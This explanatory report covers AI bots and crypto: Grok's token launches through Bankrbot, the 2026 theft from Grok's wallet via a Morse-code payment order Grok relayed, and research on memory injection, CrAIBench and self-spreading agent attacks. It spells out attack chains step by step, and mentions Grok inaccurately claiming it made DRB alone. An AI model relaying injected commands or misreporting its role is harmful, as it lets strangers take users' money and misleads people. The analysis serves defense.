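Bankrbot treated the reply as a request from Grok. It creates a wallet for each X account that interacts with it, so @grok now had one. At the time, an account needed 5 million of Bankr's own tokens, worth about $1,600, to launch a new token, and @grok's wallet didn't have enough. Someone from the Bankrbot community sent the missing tokens, according to The Block's *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* (2025), and the launch went ahead.

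Although domin had requested DRB's name and ordered its launch, and someone else had supplied the tokens that made the launch possible, Grok later posted that it had created DRB without human involvement.

BlockTempo reports that DRB's market capitalisation stayed between $1 million and $2.5 million until 9 March, when Grok called DRB the first token it had proposed. It peaked at $16.7 million that day, then fell 64% to about $6 million. After Grok posted again that DRB was the one genuine Grok token, it recovered to $15.7 million.

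The Block reported that DRB peaked above $30 million, and Peaster (2025), in *The Bankr $DRB Surge*, wrote that it reached $38 million within three days of launch. BlockTempo described $15.7 million as close to the record at around that time, so the higher peak probably came slightly later. FX Empire's *DebtReliefBot (DRB) Profile & Statistics* listed it at about $6 million by 19 May 2026, which is 84% below Peaster's peak.

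Other users soon got Grok to name 16 more tokens, which Bankrbot also launched. The Block says they hoped to profit from the "Grok brand". BlockTempo followed the best-known ones:

| Token | What the user asked Grok to name | Market capitalisation around 10 March | Change in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRB | A token | $15.7 million | +161% |
| GRK | An official Grok mascot token | $3.6 million, after a peak of $10.3 million | +1,071% |
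| PAWS | A dog-themed token | $755,000 | +945% |
| DRAI | A token | $512,000 | −43% |

The launches ended when Bankr stopped responding to Grok, which Peaster thinks secured DRB's place as the main unofficial Grok token.

### Who gained

The most reliable gains came from trading fees. Clanker's pools charged a 1% fee on every trade and split it among the token's creator, Clanker and the service that had passed on the request, such as Bankrbot. BlockTempo reports that the creator received 40% of the fee, or 0.4% of each trade, which matches Clanker's terms at the time. The Block instead reports 0.25% of the fees.

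Suppose people trade $10 million worth of a token. A 1% fee on those trades comes to $100,000, of which the creator receives $40,000. The creator receives the same amount whether the token's price doubles or collapses.

For example, a buyer who spent $1,000 near the peak and sold after a 90% fall lost about $902. The purchase cost $10 in fees and left $990 in tokens, which were worth $99 after the fall, and the sale cost another $1 in fees. The fee recipients collected $11 from the two trades. They would have collected more if the price had held up, but they lost nothing when it fell.

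The creator takes some risk by keeping the fees. Buyers pay the fee in ether and sellers pay it in the new token, so if buying and selling are equal, half of the $40,000 is in each currency. If the token then fell 90% and the price of ether didn't change, a creator who had kept both would still have $22,000, with $20,000 in ether and $2,000 in the token.

In the DRB case, the creator's share went to the wallet linked to @grok. According to Bankr's developer, cited by ForkLog, the wallet received $270,000 in three days. At 0.4% of trading volume, that implies about $67.5 million of trading, though some of the money came from other tokens that Grok had named. The Block, using blockchain data, put the total at over half a million dollars by 13 March. In the blog post *Grok's Million Dollar Moment is Loading*, the enthusiast mleejr says the total was approaching $1 million at the end of the month.

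Base promoted this as an example of AI "owning wallets, making markets, and generating revenue". But mleejr notes that only @grok's X login secured the wallet, so anyone at xAI with that login could presumably have used the money. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* describes how a thief took 3 billion DRB from the wallet in May 2026 without the login.

The launch services also benefited. The Block's *Clanker team earns $13 million in revenue from over 200,000 tokens* (2025) reports that Clanker's pools collected nearly $27 million in fees on all tokens in five months, of which Clanker's team kept over $13 million. The market capitalisation of Bankr's own token rose 59% in the three days after 8 March, a gain for anyone who already held it.

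Early buyers of DRB could profit by selling to later ones, but the reports do not show how much individual traders won or lost.

The DRB launch looks more like a stunt than an attack. domin made the request in public, did not ask Grok for anything false and did not receive the creator's fees, although he could have profited by buying early. The people who had Grok name the other 16 tokens were more clearly trying to make money from its fame, and most of the trading that followed was ordinary speculation. But there is no sign that xAI agreed to any of this. An outsider set off a financial transaction in @grok's name by asking it a question, and someone with worse intentions could have done the same.

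The OECD's database of AI incidents classes the episode as a hazard, meaning that it could lead to harm but had not done so. The entry, *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025), is a weak source because AI generated its summary from news articles. It describes Grok exploiting a loophole to create a wallet on the Solana blockchain, whereas The Block describes an ordinary wallet that Bankrbot had created on Base. The classification also doesn't account for people who bought near the peak, some of whom probably lost money given how far the price fell.

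### Naming, describing and recommending

A chatbot can suggest a name for a token, report facts about it such as its price, or recommend buying it. Grok at first only suggested the name DRB, and its post of 9 March added only that DRB was the first token it had proposed. Neither statement was a reason to expect the price to rise, but buyers responded as if Grok had recommended the token.

Sellers have used DRB's connection to Grok to promote it ever since. DRB's page on the trading site OpenSea advertises that Grok, not a marketing team, came up with the token. FX Empire's profile calls it "Grok's first token". Both descriptions are roughly accurate and present Grok's suggestion as the token's main attraction.

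Some buyers may have known that Grok had not recommended DRB and bought it anyway because they expected the token's origin to impress other people. A token's price can therefore jump after a chatbot names it, even if hardly anyone thinks the chatbot recommended it.

An AI account can also promote a token by describing it. Okoth (2025) reports in *GrokCoin* that a leading question on 7 March 2025 got Grok to suggest the name GrokCoin for a memecoin. Replying to another post, Grok gave the blockchain address of a token with that name and described it as a memecoin inspired by xAI's chatbot. Grok put the token's market capitalisation at around $17 million and warned that its value was "highly volatile".

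The warning did not put buyers off. GrokCoin's market capitalisation was over $25 million when Okoth published, and people had already traded $51.9 million worth. Many similar Grok-themed tokens were appearing, so the address was probably the most useful part of the reply for the promoter, because buyers could use it to find the token Grok had mentioned.

Okoth suspects that someone created GrokCoin and then led Grok to mention it. Whoever asked the question quickly deleted it, and the token's creator had made more than 470 others. These facts suggest, but don't prove, that the creator and the questioner were the same person. The reply with the address can't have started the token's rise, because it described the token as already worth $17 million. Grok's earlier suggestion of the name may have.

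GrokCoin is the closest documented case to a scammer using a chatbot's reply as proof that a token is sound, but Grok confirmed only that the token existed, not that it was safe. Scammers can also use invented people instead of a trusted chatbot. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Personas Drive Viral Crypto Scams on X* (2026) describes an operation that made six-figure profits using AI-generated influencers to draw people into fake giveaways and pump-and-dump schemes, in which organisers push up a token's price and then sell to later buyers.

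### Truth Terminal and GOAT

Truth Terminal, an AI persona on X, went further than Grok and openly endorsed a token. Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand, built the persona by further training one of Meta's Llama models, initially on a conversation between two other chatbots. Its posts often referred to an invented religion based on "Goatse", an obscene old internet meme. In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave the project $50,000, which brought the account wider attention.

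On 10 October 2024, the AI bot Truth Terminal posted that it would make "Goatseus Maximus" exist by continuing to write about it. Someone spent less than $2 to create a token with that name (GOAT), and several users replied to the bot with the token's address. The next day it posted, "I endorse the $GOAT token on Solana." According to CoinDesk's *Crypto Degens Baited an Experimental AI Bot Into Promoting a Memecoin* (2024), GOAT's market capitalisation rose from about $1.8 million before the bot began posting about it on 11 October to $300 million five days later.

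CoinDesk attributes Truth Terminal's promotion of GOAT partly to the token's holders, who constantly tagged the bot in posts about GOAT until it took up the subject. The Information writes that Ayrey had not prompted the bot to promote GOAT, which is consistent with CoinDesk's account. The holders' method resembles planting claims for @grok to find, except that they wanted the bot to keep posting enthusiastically about the token.

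Ayrey approved the bot's posts before they appeared, so Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* calls the label "AI agent memecoin" only half true for GOAT. Ayrey said he played no part in creating the token and kept his own holding small so that greed would not sway him. Human approval can stop a chatbot from promoting a token only if the person approving the posts wants to stop it.

*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) notes that the bot itself had a wallet containing GOAT, which rose in value to over $1 million through the bot's promotion. Other groups then sent the wallet hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of their own memecoins, hoping the bot would promote those too. When CoinDesk reported this, GOAT was still the only memecoin the bot mentioned.

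### How prices move after an AI account's posts

The best-known attempts to measure the effect of an AI account's posts are about AIXBT, an automated X account that comments on crypto markets. By January 2025 it had over 300,000 followers and was sending more than 2,000 replies a day. The crypto researcher Khemani (2025), in *Analyzing the performance, technical features and potential value accumulation path*, reviewed a week of its posts and concluded that they caused jumps in price, especially for AI-themed tokens with a market capitalisation below $100 million. Most tokens returned to normal trading within hours.

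One exception was a token called PIPPIN, which rose by more than 600% after AIXBT posted about it on 9 January. But its founder had recently announced a new software project, and Khemani thinks the post made traders notice something they had undervalued.

BeInCrypto's *AI Agent AiXBT Shilled 416 Tokens With a 48% Win Rate* reports that 48% of the 416 tokens AIXBT had promoted rose afterwards, and that the average return was 19%. Since more than half of the tokens did not rise, a few large gains may account for much of the average. The article doesn't compare these tokens with similar ones that AIXBT did not promote, so a rising market could have produced the same result.

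AIXBT also draws on what people are already discussing, so it is hard to tell whether its posts cause a token's price to rise or follow a rise that has already begun. It posted about a token called MIRA while MIRA's market capitalisation was rising from nothing to $70 million in a few hours. Anyone measuring gains from the time of such a post would credit AIXBT with a rise that other people's excitement had already started.

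Researchers have better data on human influencers. According to Indiana University's Kelley School of Business, tokens gained an average of 1.83% in the day after a crypto influencer tweeted about them. The gains began to disappear within five days, and after 30 days the average return was −6.53%. For small, lesser-known tokens, the kind people have got Grok to name, the estimated loss after 30 days was 7.9%.

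If posts by AI accounts have a similar effect, a promoter who already holds the token can sell while the price rises on the first day, and the people who bought because of the post bear the later losses.

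## How other bots come to obey a chatbot's posts

When Grok suggested the name DRB in March 2025, Bankrbot treated the suggestion as a command and launched a token with that name. An attacker who can get a chatbot to post something that a bot like this will treat as a command doesn't have to persuade any human reader. On 4 May 2026, someone used Grok and Bankrbot in this way to take 3 billion DRB from the wallet linked to @grok.

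### The five links

Call the chatbot A and the executing bot B. For a public reply by A to become an action by B, five things have to happen:

1. The attacker gets A to post a sentence that B would understand as a command.
2. B reads the post, usually because the sentence tags B.
3. B identifies A as the author.
4. B holds authority in A's name, such as the ability to send money from A's wallet.
5. B acts without asking anyone to confirm.

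If all five conditions hold, anyone who can choose A's words can make B do anything A is allowed to make it do. The attacker doesn't need A's password or access to B's computers.

B correctly identifies which account published the post, because X's login system establishes that. But B also treats the post as proof that the account's owner wanted the action. This is a reasonable assumption for most accounts, because people usually write their own posts. A public chatbot account, however, constantly posts sentences that strangers have asked for, so applying the same rule to it lets strangers spend the chatbot's money.

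Both programs are confused deputies, because the attacker uses A's authority to post under A's name and B's authority to move money. The attack can work while A is only translating a sentence and B is only carrying out a payment order from the account that owns the wallet, so their operators would not necessarily notice anything wrong.

The attack fails if any link breaks, but if a link is only made less reliable, the attacker can still succeed by trying repeatedly. If A writes the command in 1% of attempts and B always obeys, 20 independent attempts have an 18% chance of at least one success. If B never acts on A's posts, the chance is zero however often the attacker tries.

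### The theft of 4 May 2026

Bankr, the company behind Bankrbot, had created @grok's wallet automatically. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that nobody at xAI administered it. After the theft, Bankr said the wallet was tied to Grok's X account, so "whoever controls that account controls the wallet". It also said it did not hold the keys, the secret codes that authorise payments. But Bankr's software could get a payment signed after reading a post, so anyone who could get Grok to write a payment order had some control of the wallet.

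The wallet was worth robbing because it had received a share of DRB's trading fees since March 2025. Anyone could see what it held, as with any wallet on the Base blockchain.

John reports in *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* that Grok's wallet could make only limited transfers by default. Members of Bankr's membership scheme, the Bankr Club, prove their membership with a non-fungible token (NFT), which is a unique crypto token. Putting a membership NFT in a wallet unlocked all of Bankr's transfer tools for that wallet. Grok's wallet contained one by 4 May.

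CryptoSlate reconstructed the rest from posts on X. The attacker posted a payment order in Morse code, surrounded by distracting formatting. Grok translated it in a public reply, and the translation included Bankrbot's tag. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent the 3 billion DRB to the attacker's address. The security firm Zealynx reports that this took seconds.

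The Morse code probably hid the order from any filter that searched users' posts for payment orders or other bots' names. It probably also kept Bankrbot from reading the order until Grok had written it out, at which point the order appeared to come from Grok.

| Link | What happened on 4 May | What would have broken the link |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot writes a command | Grok translated the encoded order in public | Checking the translation for payment orders before posting it |
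| The bot reads it | Grok's reply tagged Bankrbot | Removing other bots' tags from Grok's replies |
| The bot identifies the author | Bankrbot matched the reply to @grok and its wallet | Ignoring all posts by @grok |
| The bot holds authority | The membership token had widened the wallet's powers | Capping transfers, or letting only the owner widen the powers |
| The bot acts without confirmation | Bankrbot sent the tokens at once | Asking the owner to approve the payment outside X |

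The approval would have to happen outside X. If Bankrbot had asked Grok in the thread whether it was sure, the attacker could have tried to get Grok to answer yes.

### Where the accounts of the theft differ

The payment is well documented. John and Zealynx cite the same transaction on Base, and Bankrbot posted on X that it had sent the tokens. The blockchain shows where the tokens went but not why Bankrbot sent them, and the evidence for why is much weaker.

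The attacker deleted the original post, and CryptoSlate could not review it. John writes that the exact text has never been recovered and mentions Morse code only as one of several techniques known from similar attacks. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* describes a request to translate Morse code and relay it to Bankrbot, but qualifies this with "allegedly". Crowdfund Insider's *DeFi and Crypto Ecosystem Faces Considerable Threats from Supply Chain Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes commands hidden in a coding query. Both descriptions may be right, since CryptoSlate mentions that the attacker may have combined Morse code with programming tricks for joining pieces of text. Morse code is still the most likely explanation, but it is based on what people on X wrote about the deleted post.

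The reports also disagree about how the membership token got into Grok's wallet. According to BeInCrypto and John, the attacker sent it. The AI Incident Database says only that the attacker "reportedly" did, and CryptoSlate says the attacker found a token that was already there. John attributes the claim that the attacker sent it to an X user called Jeremybtc, and other outlets may have relied on the same posts. Base should have a public record of who sent the token, but none of these reports cites the transaction.

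If the attacker sent the membership token, strangers could expand the powers of a wallet they didn't own, which is a serious flaw in Bankr's design. An outsider's gift of tokens had already enabled the same wallet to launch DRB. If the membership token was already in the wallet, the attacker only had to find it by looking up the wallet's contents.

Bankr blamed "a prompt-injection exploit" that got Grok to issue the instruction. Grok's account also called it prompt injection, though a chatbot's explanation adds little. The label fits Bankrbot better than Grok, because Grok did the translation the user had asked for, and that translation carried the attacker's instruction into Bankrbot's context. Bankr's description focuses mostly on Grok, whereas CryptoSlate treats the theft mainly as a failure of Bankr's controls. CryptoSlate has the better argument, because Bankr decided whose posts could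 move money and already had reason to distrust Grok's.

### What the tokens were worth and who got them back

Most reports value the stolen DRB at between $150,000 and $200,000. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* gives this range, while AMBCrypto's *AI-linked wallet drained via prompt injection in Bankr exploit* gives a narrower one of $155,000 to $180,000. BeInCrypto and John both put the value at the time of the transfer at about $174,000. Crowdfund Insider's figure of $204,000 is slightly above the range.

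The thief took 3% of DRB's 100 billion units, which would be worth about $180,000 at the market capitalisation FX Empire listed on 19 May. This is a rough check because the price could have changed in the two weeks between the theft and the listing, but it suggests the middle of the range is sound.

The thief probably received less than that. ThreatCluster's *Panewslab AI Exploit Drains $175K from Grok Wallet via Morse Code Injection*, a summary of a report by the Chinese crypto news site PANews, describes DRB's price falling by 40% and later recovering. In the simplest kind of liquidity pool, the average price over a sale is the geometric mean of the starting and final prices. For a 40% fall, that is √0.6, or about 77%, of the starting price. If the thief's sale caused the whole fall, tokens worth $174,000 beforehand would have brought in about $135,000 before fees. Other holders may also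 have sold in alarm, in which case the thief's sale lowered the price less.

The thief moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them soon after the transfer. The thief's X profile disappeared within minutes. Bankr's developer, 0xDeployer, later said that 80% of the funds had come back and that Bankr would discuss the remaining 20%, about $35,000 at the $174,000 valuation, with the DRB community.

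Some reports described the missing part as an informal bug bounty, a reward for reporting a security flaw. The DRB Task Force called it outright theft and said the attacker offered to return 80% only after the community had obtained the attacker's personal details. ThreatCluster also reports that the return came after the attacker was identified. The Task Force's version is more convincing, because someone who meant to report a flaw would probably not have sold the tokens and deleted the account first. The recovery seems to have depended on the thief leaving a trail, so a more careful thief could have kept everything.

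It is also unclear who the victim was. The wallet was in Grok's name, but a program can't own money, and nobody at xAI was managing the wallet. The AI Incident Database lists DRB holders among those allegedly harmed, presumably because the sale lowered the price of their tokens. The OECD, which had classed the token launches of March 2025 as a hazard, classes the theft as an incident because it caused actual harm to property.

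### How Bankr lost its block on Grok

Bankr had already broken this chain once, when it ended the token launches of March 2025 by stopping its bot from answering Grok. The developer's reason, quoted in ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok*, was that Grok "was not designed for responsibly managing its own wallet". While this block was in place, Bankrbot ignored Grok's posts, whatever anyone got Grok to write.

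Bankr later rewrote its agent completely, and the new version did not include the block. 0xDeployer acknowledged this after the theft and described the old block as a protection against prompt injection passing from one language model to another. Zealynx writes that the block "had been removed before launch", which could mean that somebody chose to remove it. CryptoSlate and BeInCrypto say it was accidentally left out of the rewrite, which seems more likely, since Bankr had nothing obvious to gain from obeying Grok again.

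Developers can easily lose a safeguard like this when they rewrite a program. They would probably notice if a feature that customers use stopped working, but a missing safeguard causes no error until someone sends a request the program should have refused. An automated test that sent Bankrbot a simulated post from Grok and checked that Bankrbot ignored it would have caught the omission.

The wallet also became a better target while the block was in force. Grok could not spend money, but fees kept coming in because people could trade DRB without Bankrbot's involvement. A careless reply by Grok had produced an unwanted memecoin in the wallet's first days, but could give away a large sum by the time the rewrite removed the block. None of the reports gives the date of the rewrite, so Grok's wallet may have been exposed for days or for months.

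After the theft, Bankr added a stronger block on Grok's account. 0xDeployer did not explain what makes it stronger when describing the incident. The block also does not cover other public chatbot accounts. If AskPerplexity replied to Bankrbot, for example, Bankr's usual rule would give it a wallet too, and strangers could try to empty that wallet in the same way unless Bankr had also blocked AskPerplexity.

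Bankr also pointed wallet owners to optional settings, which CryptoSlate describes as already available and BeInCrypto describes as new. One stops Bankr from acting on an account's replies on X, and it would have prevented the theft if someone had turned it on for Grok. But an owner would have to know the wallet existed to do that, and Bankr had created this one automatically. The other settings restrict API keys, the codes that let outside software use a Bankr account. They would not have helped, because the thief's order arrived in a public post.

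### The breach of 14 Bankr wallets

On 19 May, 15 days after the theft, an attacker got into 14 Bankr users' wallets and took roughly $150,000. *Bankr Halts Trading After 14 Wallets Lose $150K To AI Attack* reports that Bankr disabled transactions during its investigation and promised to reimburse the users.

The cause is disputed. SlowMist, a blockchain security company, blamed the link between Grok and Bankrbot. An expert at Halborn, another security company, thought the cause might have been a weakness in how someone stored or protected the wallets' keys. Bankr does not appear to have published a final report that settles the matter.

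The five links make SlowMist's explanation harder to accept without more evidence. Grok's posts gave an attacker authority only over Grok's own wallet. To reach the wallets of 14 other users through Grok, the attacker would have needed another flaw, such as one that made Bankrbot treat Grok's post as an order from someone else. Bankr had also said by then that it was blocking Grok again, so the block must have failed if Grok was involved.

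Bankr urged the victims to abandon the affected wallets because the attacker might have their seed phrases, the lists of words from which anyone can recreate a wallet's keys. This advice fits a custody fault better than a theft through the bot, since a thief who gets a bot to send money doesn't normally learn the seed phrase. However, Bankr may have given the advice as a precaution before it knew the cause.

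QuillAudits' *The Quill Sentinel May 2026* (2026), a newsletter from a security auditing company, also lists Bankr among the companies that lost money to compromised keys that month. Its only entry for Bankr is an undated loss of $170,000, which is closer to the amount stolen on 4 May than to the amount lost in the breach of 19 May. If the entry refers to the earlier theft, it gives the wrong cause, because that thief never obtained a key.

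On this evidence, a problem with the keys is somewhat more likely than a second attack through Grok. The cause affects what users should do. If someone had copied the keys, users would need new wallets, because having Bankrbot ignore Grok would not protect the old ones. If Bankrbot was obeying the wrong posts, new wallets on the same service would be just as exposed.

### Experiments with crypto agents

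Researchers had demonstrated a similar theft on X more than a year before Grok's wallet lost its DRB. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) studied ElizaOS, free software for building AI agents that post on social media and trade crypto. Bots built with it managed more than $25 million in total at the time.

The researchers connected an ElizaOS bot to an X account and a wallet and told it to post and respond to replies. An account with no right to the money replied asking for 0.001 ether, and the bot sent it. This first transfer was on a test network, where the currency is worthless, but the researchers then repeated the attack with real money on the main Ethereum network. Crowdfund Insider calls the Grok theft the first documented prompt injection to drain a live wallet, which is right only if one excludes experiments like this.

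The ElizaOS bot was both the chatbot and the bot that executed commands, so the attacker did not need an intermediary. Bankrbot at least checked which account had written a command before spending that account's money. The ElizaOS bot left the decision to its language model, which approved a payment because a stranger requested it.

Patlan and colleagues then marked all text from other X users as data and told the model not to follow instructions in it. This defense stopped the simple attack but failed when the bot's owner had recently made a genuine payment through another channel. That payment was in the bot's history, which made a similar request from a stranger look routine.

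ElizaOS kept one history of its conversations with all users on all platforms and consulted it before acting. In a different attack, the researchers sent a bot on the chat service Discord a message containing a made-up record of earlier exchanges, followed by a harmless question about flowers. The bot answered the question and stored the whole message. When a user later asked for a transfer on X, in a trial run on a test network, the bot sent the money to the attacker's address instead of the one the user had given.

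In the Grok theft, the attacker had to get a command posted and obeyed within one exchange. In an attack called memory injection, the attacker can instead plant text in a bot's memory and leave, and an innocent user sets off the theft later. Deleting the attacker's message from Discord or X would not necessarily remove the copy in the bot's memory.

Patlan and colleagues built CrAIBench, a set of simulated crypto tasks, to measure how often such attacks work. Its main part has 135 multi-step tasks, such as checking the price of ether and placing an order that follows the recent trend. They paired these with 564 attacks, such as swapping the token the user wanted for a worthless one. They put the attacker's text either in material the agent looked up during the task or in its record of past actions.

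They also tried three sets of standing instructions: a basic set, one that warned about suspicious instructions, and one that required the user's explicit confirmation before any transaction. All three marked outside text as data. The table combines the paper's detailed results for two of the four models.

| Model | Standing instructions | Tasks completed with no attack | Successful attacks through looked-up material | Successful attacks through memory |
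|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Basic | 90% | 74% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | Security warning | 90% | 29% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | Confirmation required | 19% | 5% | 48% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Basic | 93% | 2% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Security warning | 93% | 1% | 51% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Confirmation required | 75% | 1% | 40% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted nearly all the attacks through material it looked up, even though the researchers had made them more persuasive by including the names of the user and the model. Most of the memory attacks still succeeded under the basic instructions. An agent has some reason to distrust a web page or a stranger's post, but it has to rely on its own records to do its job.

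Requiring confirmation made both models safer, but GPT-4o completed only 19% of ordinary tasks under that rule, apparently because it kept stopping to ask. An agent that does little work gives an attacker few chances, so part of GPT-4o's improvement in security came from doing less.

The memory figures measure only what happens after a false entry is in the agent's memory, because the CrAIBench researchers put it there themselves. They do not give the chance that an attacker could plant the entry and then succeed. Companies have since replaced all four models. The more capable models in the test resisted both kinds of attack better than the weaker ones, so current models would probably do better still.

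Extra training helped more than extra instructions. Patlan and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, on 2,199 blockchain requests with versions containing false memories, along with 3,000 harmless tasks. In a separate test with single-step tasks, the success rate of memory attacks fell from 85.1% (103 of 121) to 1.7% (2 of 121). The model also completed slightly more ordinary tasks after training. But these tasks were simpler than those in the table, and an attacker who knew about the training could look for a kind of false memory it did not cover.

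A chatbot's posts might also influence bots that don't take commands from it. Patlan and colleagues describe, but did not test, an attack that uses many fake accounts to praise a token so that trading agents that follow social media buy it. The attacker then sells to them at the higher price. A hijacked chatbot could add a well-known name to the praise. The chatbot would not need a wallet, because the trading agent would spend its own owner's money. A rule against obeying other accounts' commands would not prevent the agent from buying the token.

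## Whether one hijacked chatbot can cause wider failures

The theft of 4 May 2026 took money from one wallet and lowered the price of one crypto token. In a much larger, systemic failure, trouble with one public chatbot account would cause harm in many other places. This could happen in three ways. A fault in the model or system prompt could spoil all of an account's replies at once. Bots could copy a malicious post from one another. Or people could give AI agents so much control over their accounts and money that a single post does serious damage.

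### One model and one system prompt

Getting @grok to repeat a sentence changes one reply, while editing its system prompt changes all of them. People inside xAI seem to have edited that prompt without permission twice in 2025.

In February, users who looked at Grok's prompt found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone and that Musk was not involved. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that xAI removed the instruction once people pointed it out. @grok did not start answering tags until March, so the change presumably affected only people's own chats with Grok.

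According to xAI, someone modified Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May to make it give a specific response on a political topic. For several hours, the public @grok account brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about other things, such as a baseball player's salary or the new name of the streaming service HBO Max.

Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes xAI's explanation that someone had bypassed its code review process. The company promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. Less than two months later, a faulty software update caused Grok's antisemitic posts in July, and xAI took about 16 hours to switch off the replies.

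A bad prompt can affect many replies in that time. DFRLab counted about 450,000 Grok posts over four days in June 2025, or roughly 4,700 an hour. At that rate, Grok would post about 75,000 replies in 16 hours. The median reply had only 44 impressions in the spring of 2025, but if half of those 75,000 replies had at least that many, they would have at least 1.65 million in total. This is a rough estimate, and most of the replies sent during the July breakdown were probably harmless. Still, low typical reach is much less reassuring when the fault is in the prompt than when an attacker has hijacked one reply.

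Outsiders can get this kind of control only by breaking in, as someone did on a small scale with the crypto commentary bot AIXBT. In March 2025, according to its maintainer, an intruder got into the bot's control panel and queued two instructions. The bot then sent away 55.5 ether, worth about $106,000 at the time. The maintainer said the bot's core systems were unaffected.

The intruder who broke into AIXBT used the operator's own controls, so they did not have to trick the model in public. Preventing this kind of break-in mostly takes ordinary computer security, such as limiting which employees can log in and what they can change. Making the model better at resisting prompt injection would not help much.

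An outsider without such access can still affect many replies by finding a weakness they all share, such as a wording that usually works or a subject on which the model easily finds planted material. But a shared prompt also lets the operator correct all later replies with one edit.

### Posts that bots copy

An attacker can write a post asking readers to do something and then to post the same text again. Most people would ignore it, but a bot that mistakes the text for an instruction might do both, and other bots that read its copy might do the same.

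Let k be the number of bots that read a post, p the chance that any one of them obeys it, and q the chance that a bot that obeys also reposts the instruction. On average, each bot that posts the instruction causes this many others to post it:

R = k × p × q

If R is below 1, each round of copies is smaller than the last and the chain dies out. If R is above 1, the copies tend to multiply until they run out of new bots or someone stops them. Epidemiologists use the same kind of number for infectious diseases.

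Suppose p is 0.31, which is within the wide range of success rates in tests of prompt injection, and assume q is 0.5. If four bots read each post, R is 4 × 0.31 × 0.5 = 0.62, and a chain reaches an average of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.62), or about 2.6 bots, including the first. If ten bots read each post, R is 1.55, and one bot leads to an average of about nine new copies in the fifth round and 80 in the tenth. With these values of p and q, R exceeds 1 when seven or more bots read each post.

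The values of k and q are assumptions, and nobody seems to have measured either on X. The result also depends heavily on p. In the tests by Patlan and colleagues, only 2% of attacks through looked-up material succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet under basic instructions. At that rate, a post would need more than 100 bot readers to keep spreading:

| Bots that read each post (k) | R if p = 0.31 | R if p = 0.02 |
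|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 1.55 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 15.5 | 1.00 |

The formula gives only an average. If ten bots read each post and react independently, about a third of chains would die out by chance even though R is 1.55. But bots that run on the same model would often obey or refuse together, so an attack might fail completely or spread faster than average. A platform can search for identical posts and delete them. If this cut q from 0.5 to 0.3, R would fall from 1.55 to 0.93.

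For a typical @grok reply, k is probably zero or close to it. Few bots read any given reply, and @grok normally answers only when someone tags it. To keep a chain going, each copy would have to tag another bot, as Grok's translation tagged Bankrbot in May 2026.

Some platforms could have a much higher k. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) mentions Moltbook, a social network restricted to AI agents, where 2.6 million agents registered in the first weeks. Registered agents aren't necessarily active, but a post there could have many more bot readers than one on X.

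### Experiments on spread between agents

The strongest evidence that malicious text can spread between AI agents comes from *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a simulation published in September 2026. It simulates personal assistants that each have their own memory, work for one user and can't communicate directly. Its main dataset has 36 fictional settings, including customer support and social gatherings, in which 3 to 12 people have their assistants read, write and edit documents that the people then share.

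The attacker plants instructions in one document. They spread only if an assistant reads that document, keeps the instructions in its memory and later puts them into a new document, which another user's assistant then reads. In larger simulations with the model GPT-5.6 Luna, the attack reached 60% to 80% of the assistants, and some chains were eight steps long.

The attack needed a lot of help to spread. When assistants carried the instructions only in memory, they paraphrased them or left parts out, so the attack weakened at each step. In the main experiments, the assistants instead sent each new document to the attacker's server, which inserted a fresh copy of the instructions. The researchers also had an AI agent revise the attack repeatedly, separately for each target model, until it survived at least two steps in trials. Blocking assistants from sending documents to outside servers would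 stop the main version of the attack.

Shared documents can also spread an attack better than most social media posts, because people who receive a report from a colleague often have a reason to ask their assistant to read it, whereas most chatbot replies attract little attention. *Share-Borne AI Virus* mentions an earlier experiment that used social media posts to carry instructions between coding agents. The instructions did not reach a second step. Because that experiment is closer to the situation on X, its result is some evidence against a self-copying attack working there, although a better attack might have succeeded.

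*Agents of Chaos* describes tests on working agents instead of a simulated office. Over two weeks in early 2026, twenty researchers tried to make a small group of agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts, lasting memories and Discord access. Four ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. In one test, a researcher tried to spread a malicious instruction by broadcasting it to agents, but the agent recognised the problem and refused.

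One refusal is weak evidence that p is low. Shapira and colleagues designed their study to find failures, which a single example can demonstrate, and did not estimate how often they happen. In other cases, they saw agents pass unsafe practices to other agents and share libellous claims.

They also found that the agents rarely worked unprompted, even when instructed to. Faulty scheduling software may have been part of the reason. An agent that waits for a person to start each task has fewer chances to copy a malicious message, but companies now sell agents meant to keep working while their users are away.

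### Agents with access to accounts and cards

xAI launched one such product, Grok Bot, on 11 August 2026. As Copes (2026) explains in *A deep dive into Grok Bot*, it is separate from the Grok chatbot on X. A Grok Bot does private work for its own user. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), published under xAI's newer name, describes agents that have their own computer in the cloud, sign in to the user's tools and work across apps and inboxes. Meta's Muse is another always-on personal agent.

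SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot security* explains that a bot normally acts as the signed-in user and has no identity or credentials of its own. It can connect to Gmail, GitHub and X, and to the payment services Stripe Link and Shop Pay. An attacker who gained control of the bot could therefore act in the user's name on the connected services.

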